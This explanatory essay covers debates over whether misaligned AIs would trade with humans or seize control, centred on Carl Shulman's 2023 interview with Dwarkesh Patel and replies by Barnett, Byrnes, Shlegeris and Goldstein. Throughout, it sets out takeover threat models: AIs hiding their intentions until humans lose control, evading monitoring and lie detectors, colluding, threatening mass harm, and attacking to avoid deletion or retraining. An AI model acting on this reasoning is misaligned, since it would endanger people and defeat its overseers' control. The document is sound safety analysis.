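# Would misaligned AIs take over or trade? Carl Shulman's 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and the later debate

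## How an AI's choice between trade and takeover can be compared

An AI whose goals differ from its developers' goals could pursue its own in two broad ways. It could work, own property, invest and trade under rules that others also follow, or it could seize control and take what it needs. The better option for the AI depends on what it expects to get from each and how likely a takeover attempt is to succeed.

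The researcher Carl Shulman and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel discuss this question throughout a seven-hour conversation, which Patel released in two parts in June 2023. The second part, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, was released on 26 June and discusses at length how AIs might overthrow human governments. Shulman put the chance of this at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. He had by then been writing about the risks of advanced AI for more than a decade. When he gave the Oxford talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he was an independent scholar with funding from the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and had previously worked at a hedge fund.

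A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. It need not be malicious; the standard example is a system that wants as many paperclips as possible. Takeover means AIs seizing control from human governments by force or deceit. In the conversation with Patel, Shulman excluded futures in which humanity freely decides that AIs are people too and shares power with them, which he thinks is a good outcome to aim for. By this definition, an AI that lawfully becomes richer than any human has not taken over.

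### Why many goals give a reason to acquire resources

Worries about misaligned AI usually start from the observation that AIs with very different goals would find some of the same means useful. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would be driven to protect themselves, to keep their goals from being modified, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the general idea instrumental convergence. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants proofs of theorems can both do more with extra energy and computers, and neither can keep pursuing its goal if someone switches it off.

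Researchers dispute how much this predicts. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events toward one of a finite number of outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws the value it puts on each outcome at random, favoring none, and asks which choices most such agents would make. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but the agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. If one path keeps outcomes A and B open and another keeps C and D open, which is better depends on the agent's goals. But a position of absolute power, from which the agent can reach every outcome, is at least as good as any other whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore expects the claim to predict more about agents that have a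 good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

A reason to acquire resources is a reason for takeover only if takeover is the better way to acquire them. Wages, dividends and purchases add to what an agent controls, just as theft does. Money is useful to almost everyone, and most people get it by working.

### The decision rule

Three values and one probability are enough for a first comparison. Let T be the value to the AI of trading, W the value of a successful takeover and F the value of a failed one, all measured by the AI's own goals. Let p be the chance of success as the AI estimates it. An attempt is worth p × W + (1 − p) × F on average, and an AI that maximizes expected value will prefer it to trading when that sum is larger than T. Rearranged, takeover pays when

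p > (T − F) / (W − F).

The right-hand side is the takeover threshold. Suppose that success would give the AI all resources, failure would leave it with none, and trade would give it 1%. If value rises in proportion to resources, the threshold is 1%, and the AI should attempt takeover at almost any realistic chance of success. If value rises with the square root of resources, so that each addition matters less than the one before, 1% of the resources gives 10% of the value (the square root of 0.01 is 0.1), and the threshold is 10%. If 1% of the resources satisfies the AI completely, trade is worth as much to it as a successful takeover (T equals W), so the threshold is 100% and the AI never gains by attempting takeover.

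A larger share from trade changes the result a good deal:

| How value rises with resources | Threshold when trade brings 1% | Threshold when trade brings 25% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1% | 25% |
| With the square root | 10% | 50% |
| Not at all beyond 1% | Takeover never pays | Takeover never pays |

If value is proportional to the share of resources an AI gets, an AI that gives itself a 30% chance of winning attacks whether trade offers it 1% or 25%. If value rises with the square root of the share, it attacks when trade offers 1% but trades when trade offers 25%. Much of the later debate, including Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI would do better by gaining wealth lawfully than by going to war, concerns how large the AI's share from trade would be and how much would be lost in a war.

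The threshold also depends on the value of failure. The example sets this at zero, but an AI might regard some consequences of defeat as worse than having nothing. If value is proportional to resources, trade brings 1% of them, and failure is as bad as losing a tenth of them, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. The alarming case is an AI whose operators are about to delete it or retrain it toward other goals. It may expect no more from good behavior than from a failed revolt. T then equals F, the threshold is zero, and any chance of success makes a takeover attempt the better option.

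The rule also leaves out time. An AI that trades today can still attack later, so the value of trading includes the value of keeping that option. An AI that is growing stronger has a reason to wait, but rivals can remove that reason. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) describes several AIs, each of which could win if it prepared for long enough but knows that another may move first. Suppose an AI would succeed with a probability of 20% now and 50% in a year, but there is a 70% chance that a rival will act in the meantime and shut it out. Waiting would reduce its chance of success to 15%, so if it is going to attack at all, it should do so now. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many fairly weak AIs revolt for this reason, even though each knows it will probably lose.

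Sotala points out that an AI that tries to take over too early might still kill hundreds of millions of people before anyone contained it. A low threshold for attempting takeover is therefore dangerous even if AIs have little chance of winning.

### Cheap goals and credible promises

Shulman made this comparison before the interview, in his 2010 paper *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He considered how threatening the drives Omohundro described would be in an AI that could plausibly, but not confidently, defeat humanity. He argued that they are less threatening than analyses of very powerful AIs suggest, because such an AI is less likely to win a fight and therefore has less motive to fight. In his view, the most important factor is the expected utility of cooperation (T) relative to that of successful aggression (W) and of failure (F).

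Shulman offered two measures in case reliably safe AIs prove impossible to build. The first is to give AIs satiable goals, which a small amount of resources meets almost fully, so that more adds little. This raises T nearly to W. A designer could, for example, build an AI that gets nearly its maximum reward from a signal that its operators keep sending and can cut off if they suspect misbehavior. Even an AI confident of victory would then gain next to nothing from fighting. But the design could also make the AI less honest, because it gives the AI a motive to hide anything its operators might take for misbehavior.

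Designers need less control over an AI's goals to make them satiable than to align the AI fully. They need to control how fast the AI's satisfaction levels off, but they can be wrong about much of what satisfies it. Even this takes some control over its goals, and a misaligned AI by definition has goals its designers did not intend.

The second measure changes the AI's circumstances. Humans would credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by successful aggression. In the worked example, a promise that raises the AI's share from 1% to 25% also raises the threshold from 1% to 25% under proportional value. The promise has this effect only if the AI believes it. A promise that humans could withdraw as soon as the AI had done its work would add little to T.

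Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* revives the first idea without requiring developers to design the AI's goals in advance. If an AI turns out to have unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, its developers could satisfy them. The AI would then have less to gain from disempowering the developers. It would also have something to lose, because they would stop satisfying its preferences if they noticed dangerous behavior. Redwood Research adds that the practice would make an AI more willing to reveal such preferences, which partly addresses the worry about concealment. The policy would not work for an AI whose goals always call for more.

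### What happens when force is nearly free

Two MIRI researchers, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), formalized the opposing case, that powerful AIs would take rather than trade. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* is partly a reply to Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that intelligent machines would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for most goals.

Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent assigns its resources to regions and acts in each one. Resources make more actions possible, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent values the final state by adding up the values it puts on the regions, and it follows whichever feasible plan makes that sum largest. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the sum. One can think of humans as living in such a region.

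The central result concerns what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a course of action in a region that may tie up resources for a while but eventually returns them and yields new ones. Their example is solar panels, which produce more energy than it takes to make them. If a cheap lunch in the human region would supply what the agent needs to do better in the other regions than it could without drawing on the human one, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the human region. This holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the state of the human region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that state can matter to it. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, summarized the condition as the resources being worth more than what the agent gives up to extract them.

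Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Earth would meet that condition. Each square meter of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day. Although space holds far more energy, an AI would have reason to leave Earth's energy alone only if it expected to lose more than it gained by taking it.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade and cooperate as long as this yields more than taking the resources by force or other means would. Waser's expectation therefore holds while trade is the easiest way to get resources from humans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call that assumption reasonable only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

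The argument for takeover depends mostly on that condition, because the theorems do not single out force. They show that the agent will draw resources from the human region, and paid work there could count as a cheap lunch too. To conclude that the agent will use force, one must also assume that a strong enough agent has some action available that brings in far more than trade. Every action in the model also has a known result, so failure is impossible, p is 1, F drops out, and the decision rule reduces to whether W is greater than T. The result also applies only partly to satiable goals, since an agent that already has all it can use cannot do better than u. Tarsney objects more broadly that a theorem resting on such particular rules for regions and resources gives limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

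The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith observed in 2024 that the classic informal case for AI risk depends heavily on the same assumption, that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high probability of success and by many different routes. He said his own earlier report on power-seeking had somewhat neglected the details, and that Shulman's conversation with Patel had helped show him their importance.

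Carlsmith's framework starts with whether an AI can make and carry out long plans, and whether it cares about outcomes far enough ahead to benefit from a takeover. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. He then considers the AI's incentives, which closely match the decision rule: how content it would be with its best peaceful option, how much it wants what success would bring, how bad it finds failure, and how likely success is. He also includes inhibitions, meaning an aversion to the acts a takeover would require, such as lying or killing.

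If takeover is easy, most of these considerations stop mattering. When the probability of success, p, is close to 1, the AI can ignore what it would lose by failing, and a slight preference for ruling is enough. Even satiable goals give weak protection. If 1% of the resources provides 99.9% of the possible value, an AI with a 99.99% chance of success still does better by attacking. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. Inhibitions also fail when there are many ways to take over, because an AI that will not lie can look for a way that doesn't require lying.

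The threshold matters again once success is well short of certain. Knowing that the AI tends to want more is then not enough to predict its choice, which also depends on how much it would gain over its best peaceful option and how bad it would consider defeat. If there are only a few routes to takeover, such as hacking data centers or deceiving people, even a rough aversion to hacking or deceit might rule them out.

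Defenders of the classic argument can reply that AI will not stay in this middle range, and that the systems to worry about are those that could take over easily. Carlsmith accepts much of this, though he has some hope of avoiding a world in which any single AI has such an advantage. He argues for studying the weaker systems because they come first. If their incentives favor cooperation, people can use them for alignment research and cybersecurity before the stronger ones arrive.

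## What Shulman said about when takeover would pay

In part 2 of the interview, Patel never directly asks Shulman why misaligned AIs would not simply trade. For most of the conversation, the two assume that the AIs want control and discuss how they might get it. Two exchanges come close to the question. At 00:53:49, Patel says that colonizers had a reason to spare the people they conquered, because those people were much of what made the territory valuable. AIs that wanted to dominate another civilization might have no such reason. At 02:01:36, he observes that a very clever human could in theory gain power through theft and manipulation, and suggests that people rarely do so because they have internalized moral prohibitions.

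Shulman's replies to these and other questions imply five conditions that make takeover more attractive to an AI:

- It no longer needs human workers.
- It can act together with other AIs.
- Retaliation does not deter it.
- Nobody else is strong enough to keep it in check.
- Waiting could cost it its chance.

The list is a reconstruction of Shulman's view. He does not say which condition matters most or whether takeover would require all of them.

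### How long AIs would need people

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the first part of Patel's interview, Shulman describes a period in which AIs and people would have a lot to offer each other. He expects AIs to speed up AI research before they transform other industries, because better software can run at once on existing chips, while machines that act in the physical world take longer to make. The result would be plenty of expert thinking and a shortage of hands (01:44:52). Manufacturers produce only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while billions of people have hands that they use for only a small part of their working day. An AI could use a phone and headset to guide an untrained worker. Shulman thinks this could raise typical output five- or tenfold by bringing workers around the world closer to rich-country productivity.

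The period when human hands were still valuable would be short. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year. Shulman estimates that if it produced a similar mass of robots instead, it could make a billion human-sized ones a year, and that an industry ten times as large could make 10 billion. Robots can work around the clock, so human hands would lose their value once robots were about as numerous as people.

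Shulman assumes that expanding this fast would raise capital costs tenfold, because a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years would have to earn back most of its cost in one. He expects mass production, better designs and the disappearance of labor costs to make up for this. A robot that costs $50,000 and does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year pays for itself within months. He concludes that in less than a year, people and converted factories could build enough robots to outproduce human hands, and that the robot population could then double within months.

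On these figures, AIs would depend on human labor for perhaps a year or two after they became able to do the cognitive work. Shulman tells Patel in part 2 that his views are contrarian, and economists usually expect bottlenecks to prevent such rapid growth. If replacing human workers took decades, AIs would have a reason to keep trading with people during that time.

METR, an organization that informs the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, has published an independent assessment of the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic in October 2026. Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind formed a partnership in January 2026 to put DeepMind's AI models into humanoid robots for industrial work, beginning with the car industry, according to Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* (2026).

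### Working first, taking over later

In Shulman's central case, AIs work first and take over later. Early on, they gain control of the computers they run on and the software meant to supervise them, without anyone noticing. They then carry on with their jobs, while companies and governments receive good reports and keep building chip factories, computers and robots. Shulman tells Patel at 00:22:53 that the takeover may consist of humans giving an order to a largely automated military and finding that it does not obey.

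Patel asks why people would have let anyone build a robot army. Shulman points to distrust between states. A country a year or two ahead can hold back without much risk, but if two countries are nearly level, each may fear being left helpless against the other. He adds at 00:27:58 that even if nobody builds a formal military, AIs will be operating the factories.

People would learn little from years of useful work about what the AIs will do when nobody can stop them. At 02:14:03 in part 1, Shulman compares the problem to King Lear's. Lear hands his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him, and they stop being kind once he has lost his power. An AI may want high reward for its own sake, or it may want to protect some other goal from retraining. Either way, it has good reason to behave well and keep its bargains while humans control its training and can alter or delete it.

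Later in part 2, Patel asks whether the AIs' reliance on complex global supply chains would protect people. Shulman thinks it would help only a little in his central case, because those supply chains would be used to build the automated industry that makes human workers unnecessary. It would constrain AIs more if they revealed themselves early, while they still depended on large data centers that are easy to find and attack. He thinks the main benefit of a concentrated supply chain is that it lets governments regulate AI development before any of this begins.

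### Allies, rivals and retaliation

Many safety plans rely on some AIs to police others. At 00:01:08, Shulman tells Patel that this could fail if all the AIs would like to take over and they act at the same time, because none of them would stop the others. Developers may also use the same model to do a task and to judge the result, so a motive that arises in training can turn up in both roles.

AIs that cannot cooperate are in a different position, which Shulman compares at 00:54:35 to that of lions with neighboring territories. A lion that attacks a rival risks being killed, and if it wins, it has removed only one of many competitors. The lions that stayed out of the fight gain the most. AI factions that coordinate badly could likewise destroy each other to the benefit of bystanders, so each has a reason to avoid war.

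Fear of retaliation helps keep the peace between nuclear powers, but Shulman doubts it would restrain AIs. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training. He thinks goals that survive this process are unlikely to put much weight on any single copy's survival. The AIs could then accept a war that destroyed most of them, as long as some copies survived with the means to rebuild.

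Those means would be hard to get. Making advanced chips today takes huge supply chains, so the AIs would need either a very large stock of equipment or much better technology for making tools from a small base. Once they had either, Shulman tells Patel, nothing would stop them from using weapons of mass destruction against everyone else. Deterrence might therefore work on early AIs but fail on later ones.

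Threats could also protect the AIs. A government might hesitate to destroy their data centers if the AIs had shown that they could kill most of its citizens. Patel objects that governments should prefer even terrible losses to losing all power. Shulman replies that governments would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true. He does not think such threats would be enough for a takeover on their own, but they could hold off many countermeasures while the AIs built their own industry.

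### Why clever people rarely seize power

Shulman thinks Patel's appeal to moral prohibitions leaves out how little power any one person has. At 02:02:38 he points out that people are roughly equal in physical strength and that everyone else vastly outnumbers any individual. A successful thief cannot use the proceeds to become a million people, let alone staff all the world's armies. Even a would-be dictator needs a large coalition of supporters.

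In Shulman's account, human morality developed among hunter-gatherers, where someone who stole and murdered was likely to be killed by a group of others. Over many generations this favored people with milder tempers, and Shulman cites the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's work on how tame humans are compared with chimpanzees. Developers can try to give AIs similar inhibitions, but AIs can copy themselves and could come to make up most of the population and all of the armed forces. He therefore thinks an AI takeover would be more like a coup or revolution than like the acts of a lone criminal.

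He applies the same reasoning to government. He says democracies are easier to keep stable when most soldiers and police come from the majority of citizens, because soldiers are less likely to fire on protesters who resemble them. Robot forces would remove this check. Shulman calls it a new problem to constrain a large AI population that could take over at once if it coordinated, and to protect humans from being "expropriated or killed." This is his most direct statement in part 2 about human property, and it implies that respect for that property depends on who holds military power and what they want.

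### When to act

In Shulman's central case, AIs do very well by waiting. He tells Patel at 00:29:56 that if no AI acts too soon, people will build everything the takeover requires. But AIs may compete over when it happens. One that expects a newer generation to replace it may prefer to act while it still can. An AI may also worry that people will discover its plans while it waits. Such an AI has less to lose, which lowers its takeover threshold, but an early attempt is also less likely to succeed because its computers are still few and exposed.

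Shulman also considers, at 02:20:05, what happens if AIs think a thousand or a million times as fast as people, and wars and expropriations keep pace with the AIs' experience of time. If AIs think a thousand times as fast as humans and expropriate humanity on average once in every thousand years of their own experience, humans would face expropriation about once a year. At a constant risk, they would have a 37% chance of getting through one calendar year without being expropriated and less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through ten. For a 99% chance of lasting a century, the rate would have to fall to about once in ten million years of AI experience.

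The risk might not rise in proportion to thinking speed, since armies and factories still take calendar time to build. Shulman also sees an advantage in the faster pace, because people who neglect dangers that seem a century away would pay attention to a war that could come this year. He told Patel that this would give them a strong reason to set up very stable institutions, such as treaties banning war and weapons of mass destruction.

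### Trade as a way to take over

Shulman also describes AIs that trade in order to take over. At 00:37:02 he imagines that AIs have escaped human control and approach countries that are behind in AI. They offer advanced technology in return for workers and infrastructure to build robots and data centers that the AIs would control. The knowledge they could sell might be worth as much as the planet. The countries would have reason to distrust the AIs, but the AIs could hand over some benefits at once and warn each country that a rival might accept the deal if it refused.

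Patel finds it hard to believe that any government would be foolish enough to agree. Shulman replies that the AIs could argue that they never elected the officials who govern them, that they have no wish to harm humanity, and that giving their partners a better deal afterwards "wouldn't be that costly." He adds that this is "not totally unbelievable."

If keeping humans comfortable takes a tiny share of all resources, an AI that seizes everything can do it and still have nearly everything, so the small share does not make takeover less attractive. It does make the AIs' promise to keep humans comfortable easier to believe, but nobody can enforce that promise once the AIs are in control.

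Shulman compares an AI takeover to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Small bands of Spaniards could win local battles, but they would have lost a war in which everyone opposed them. They won because groups that resented Aztec rule joined them and supplied the vast majority of the fighters. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. Patel adds the example of the British East India Company, which played Indian kingdoms off against one another. Shulman thinks AIs might need fewer allies than the conquistadors did, because they could quickly make each ally much stronger.

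### What stands in the way

Patel says he is surprised that Shulman is not more pessimistic. Shulman answers (01:14:48) that AIs planning a takeover would be in an "astonishingly difficult" position as long as humans controlled the computers. Training adjusts a model toward whatever its evaluators rate highly, so these AIs would have to keep producing work, including plans for suppressing a robot rebellion, that looks excellent whenever humans check it.

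In part 1, Shulman tells Patel that developers can have a large effect by checking a small sample of an AI's work. Criminals would ignore police who caught one crime in a million, but if developers inspect a thousand random pieces of work from billions of copies of an AI and train on the results, they change the entire next generation. They can also reward an AI for devising tests that would expose its own bad intentions, and no human conspirators have had to work under such conditions.

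Patel raises the case of a Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, who could do good research while passing on secrets. Shulman answers that the project's supervisors could not rewire the spy's brain every time he was slightly more or less helpful. Patel also suggests that punishing an AI whenever a lie detector catches it would produce a better liar. Shulman proposes testing this by training AIs to fool the detector and seeing whether they succeed. If the AIs succeed, governments will at least know that they cannot rely on the detector.

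Shulman acknowledges in part 1 that the same training could also replace honesty with a habit of being honest only when a lie would be caught. This could happen because when evaluators mistakenly mark a true answer as false, an AI that always tells the truth scores worse than one that tells them what they want to hear.

His other main source of hope is the kind of inhibition that Carlsmith later included in his framework. At 01:56:13 he describes an AI that wants a different future than its developers do but is strongly averse to lying. Developers can check whether an AI lied or stole much more easily than whether its long-term goals are good, so they have a better chance of training such rules in. An AI might try to remove its own aversions, but Shulman hopes they would rule out enough plans, for long enough, that people could use the AI's help to align later AIs. In part 1 he gives an aversion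 to violence the same role.

These safeguards make a takeover less likely to succeed or less acceptable to the AI, but they do not make trade more rewarding. Shulman explains his relative optimism to Patel without claiming that AIs would get more of what they want by trading peacefully.

### The odds, and a shared society

Shulman puts the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five. In part 1, he tells Patel that such a takeover would come with "a big chance that we're all killed." In the 2000s he might have said 10%, partly because he expected people to have more time to prepare. His 2023 estimate is far below the 95% or more that he attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and well above the few percent or less that he reports from the forecasting site Metaculus.

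The figure includes the chance that AIs turn out to be misaligned, so it does not show how often a misaligned AI would prefer takeover to trade. Shulman attributes roughly comparable parts of humanity's chance of avoiding takeover to safety work done in advance and to a "genuinely terrifying" final period in which people finish that work using AIs they cannot fully trust.

Shulman says at 01:05:06 that the joint society of humans and AIs he hopes for would not indefinitely treat most of its intelligent members as property. His reasons are moral, but such a society would also let AIs gain more without using force.

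Patel worries that humans in such a future would be like an endangered species, dependent on the kindness of stronger beings. Shulman replies that many people who could not defend themselves in a fight still live safely today because the people who run the legal system want to protect their rights. He says humans with AI lawyers and advisers who really were on their side could be safe in the same way, assuming someone has solved alignment.

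### Human property in the 2024 interview

Shulman returned to the subject a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He expects the new economy to be so productive that a small share of it could give every human a very high standard of living. But an equal income for every human and every AI would not protect people for long. AIs can run on much less than humans need to live, and they could use their income to make more AIs. As their number grew, each share would shrink until it could support an AI but not a person.

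His solution is a pension or an endowment of wealth for existing humans that the government cannot later tax away. It would have to survive enormous political change, since one calendar year could be a million years of experience for the fastest AIs. He suggests that people could make the first AIs sincerely want humans to survive, even though humans are expensive, and motivate them to keep later institutions from changing this. Human property would then be safe because the AIs wanted it to be, but a misaligned AI may not want that.

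He also doubts that self-interest would protect people from human rulers. Dictators today need their citizens as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, which limits how badly they can treat them. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that automation would remove these checks on expropriation and murder. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that rulers might still keep the rule of law for their own protection, because they could not be sure how they would fare once agreements were no longer honored. Shulman agreed, but said that automated police could obey a single dictator as easily as a parliament or an electorate, and that whoever set this up could make it very hard to change.

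## Barnett's argument that lawful wealth beats war, and its critics

Shulman expects automation to remove most of the reasons the strong now have for sparing the weak. Matthew Barnett, who works at the automation startup Mechanize, also expects AIs to end up doing most of the world's work and holding most of its power, but he thinks they will gain that power by earning money.

Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that can own property and sell its labor can buy what it wants, and that a more capable AI can earn more. A takeover might fail, and the plan might leak, especially if it needs many allies. War also destroys resources that a bargain would save. He concluded that rational AIs will usually compromise, even if their goals are nothing like ours. In terms of the decision rule, Barnett thinks that trade is worth a lot to an AI (T is high), that an AI would fare badly if a takeover failed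 (F is low), and that success is less likely than people assume.

If Barnett is right, developers can succeed without giving AIs human values. He thinks it is much easier to create an AI that does what its employer wants for the wages than one that does so because it shares the employer's values. He adds that AIs may still need some cultural assimilation and some inclination to avoid violence.

### Getting rich within the law

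Barnett uses the standard example of an AI that wants paperclips. Someone hires it, it does the job well, and it spends its wages on paperclips. If it is about as capable as a human, theft or violence could get it imprisoned or deactivated, and it would then acquire no paperclips.

Barnett also makes the stronger claim that an AI could accumulate wealth lawfully at no loss by its own values. That holds for AIs as a group if they end up with nearly everything anyway. Suppose they would lawfully come to own 95% of all resources, and a war would destroy a fifth of the total. Even a certain victory would then leave them with 80%, so AIs that value resources in proportion to their quantity would never gain by fighting.

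By contrast, a single AI that expects to own 1% lawfully but could seize the remaining 80% for itself has a takeover threshold of only 1.25%. High skill may not bring it high wages, because anyone who can copy a brilliant AI engineer can hire a thousand of them, and competition between the copies pushes their pay down toward the cost of running one more.

European colonizers are the obvious historical counterexample. Their manufactured goods were valuable enough to buy large tracts of land cheaply, yet they often took land by force. Barnett's general account of trade between unequal parties suggests a reply. He argues that when such trade doesn't happen, the usual reason is a failure to coordinate. For example, people would gladly give mosquitoes stored cattle blood if they would stop biting, and this would be cheaper than eradicating them, but nobody can make an agreement with a mosquito.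 AIs, by contrast, will know human languages and can sign contracts.

This explains why trade with AIs is possible, but the colonizers could trade too. They bought land, signed treaties and recruited local allies, and still gained from conquest. People also only want mosquitoes to leave them alone, whereas an AI may want the land and energy that humans own. Barnett answers that an agent should compare the downsides of the available methods, and that anyone who expects technology to make extermination easier faster than it makes trade easier has to show why.

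### Giving AIs a lawful route

An AI can't get rich lawfully if the law treats it as property. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposed letting AIs own property, make contracts and bring legal claims, an idea he took from the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. He expects the first AI agents with goals of their own to be too weak to take over the world, so they would try to hide those goals or escape before their operators could modify them or shut them down. Legal rights would make trade more valuable to these AIs, which otherwise have almost nothing to lose.

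He presents the proposal as a complement to controls on AIs. It would not work for an AI whose final goal is theft itself, but he thinks few possible agents have that goal. He also gave moral reasons for it in early 2025, in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* and *AI welfare vs. AI rights*.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied under the post in December 2024 that, by the same reasoning, we should give burglars our money so they don't have to sneak around. Whatever the law allows, some AIs will want things it forbids. An AI allowed to own property can make more paperclips than one that isn't, but it could make even more if it were also allowed to start pandemics.

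Byrnes imagines an AI that would double its wealth if the humans it works with fell ill and died, and that has a 40% chance of being caught if it secretly releases a pathogen. If the AI would lose everything when caught, and values each unit of wealth equally, it releases the pathogen because its 60% chance of escaping detection is above the 50% it needs. If the value it places on wealth rises only with the square root of the amount, it needs a chance of about 71%, so it stays within the law. Property rights give the AI more to lose, but they do not ensure that the loss outweighs the gain.

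Barnett answered that a pandemic would be a bad plan in the near term, because it would cause a recession and the survivors would retaliate. He thinks that later, when AIs no longer need to fear humans, they will also have little reason to harm them. He compares this to hunter-gatherers today, who are easy to defeat but hardly ever stand in anyone's way. This argument applies only to harming people who are obstacles, not to harming people who own something useful. Hunter-gatherers have lost a great deal of land to farmers and loggers who had no quarrel with them.

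Barnett considers a similar objection about wild animals, which people kill incidentally when they clear forests. He replies that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and might enhance their own minds to keep up with AIs. He adds that AIs may want a norm against mistreating less capable agents, because newer models will one day make them obsolete.

Byrnes doubts that such norms would hold. He thinks about 99% of people intrinsically want to do what those they respect would approve of, and that this is why most police officers and judges are honest. In a population where no one had that motive, the enforcers would also break the rules whenever they would benefit. Barnett thinks people learned to respect property and contracts because these institutions worked, and that rational AIs facing similar problems would learn to do the same. Neither has direct evidence about AIs, but Byrnes's point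 makes the success of human law weaker evidence for Barnett's view than it first appears, because people with a conscience have always run it.

In June 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for controlling untrusted AIs, proposed a compromise in a comment on the same post. Companies would pay AIs for their work and also use security measures to stop them from abusing their access, as a bank does with its tellers. He guessed that he would favor making it easier for AIs to have property rights. Barnett replied that payment means little to an AI that can't be sure it will be able to spend the money. He compared such an AI to a human created by aliens in a laboratory. The aliens promise to compensate the human for admitting to goals they dislike, but few people would confess, because the aliens will freeze anyone who does until some later date.

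### Whether AIs could conspire

Barnett claims that allies make a takeover riskier. If a plot needs 20 independent AI factions and each has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nobody talks is only 36%. A faction that defects could expose the others and ask humans for a reward. Humans can offer contracts that courts will enforce, while AIs planning to overthrow the legal system have to rely on one another's promises, which is a reason revolutionaries often turn on one another.

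The calculation changes if the factions are not independent. Twenty copies of one model that reason alike might all keep quiet or all confess, and the chance of secrecy could then be close to 95%. Shlegeris thinks this is his main disagreement with Barnett. He finds collusion among AIs much more plausible than Barnett does, because Barnett expects AI capabilities to develop more gradually and be spread more widely.

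Defection also helps humans only if they can tell an honest informer from one that is framing its rivals, which may be impossible if AIs are far smarter than people. The conspirators might arrange for each faction to keep some power after the takeover, so that none has to rely on the others' promises. And an AI that wants a large part of all future resources may doubt that humans will offer it as much as the other AIs would. Defection therefore seems most likely while AIs are only modestly superhuman and at least some of them have goals that take few resources to satisfy.

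### Why wasteful wars happen

Barnett's claim that war is wasteful comes from the bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Goldstein's paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory and reaches a gloomier conclusion. In a forum post of the same title introducing the paper, Goldstein wrote that a comment thread between Barnett and the computer engineer Wei Dai had partly inspired it.

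Suppose humans and AIs are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the remaining 80 to the winner. If the AIs have a 30% chance of winning, war is worth 24 to them and 56 to humans. Peace saves the 20 that war would destroy, so any peaceful division that gives the AIs between 24 and 44 is better for both sides than fighting. This is true whatever the two sides want the resources for, so different goals alone do not explain war. Fearon looked for what prevents the two sides from reaching a deal.

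Disagreement about who would win is one obstacle to a deal. In the example, no deal can satisfy both sides if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. If the AIs believe they have a 99% chance and humans believe they have a 50% chance, the AIs will demand at least 79 and humans at least 40. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between humans and AIs because test scores do not translate into odds of victory, there have been no earlier wars to learn from, and a pathogen that would devastate humans would do nothing to AIs. Both sides would also have reason to bluff. Many people may see no need to bargain at all because they assume that AIs will always be docile tools.

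AIs could reduce the disagreement by demonstrating what they can do. But a demonstration may reveal the method or do serious harm, and AIs whose main advantage is surprise would lose that advantage.

The other obstacle is a commitment problem, which can cause war even if both sides agree on the odds. Suppose that everyone knows the AIs' chance of winning will rise from 30% to 95%:

| | AIs' chance of winning | Value of war to AIs | Value of war to humans | Most that humans can get from a bargain |
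|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 24 | 56 | 76 |
| Later | 95% | 76 | 4 | 24 |

The AIs might promise to leave humans 60 forever. Both sides would prefer that to war now, since humans would get 60 instead of 56 and the AIs 40 instead of 24. But once the AIs can expect 76 from fighting, they have no reason to settle for 40. Humans can foresee this, so they should expect at most 24 from peace, compared with 56 from fighting now. The resulting war leaves both sides worse off than the promised split would have, even though neither has misjudged anything.

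The two sides can sometimes still reach a peaceful bargain if the AIs give humans more resources before the balance of power shifts. Suppose that 100 units of resources become available each year, that war permanently cuts this by a fifth, and that the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95% after the first year. The AIs could let humans have all 100 units in the first year. Over two years, humans would then get at most 124 from peace and could expect 112 from war, so they would keep the peace. Over three years, they would get at most 148 from peace and could expect 168 from war, so they would fight. The longer the period after the shift, the less an early transfer can make up for it.

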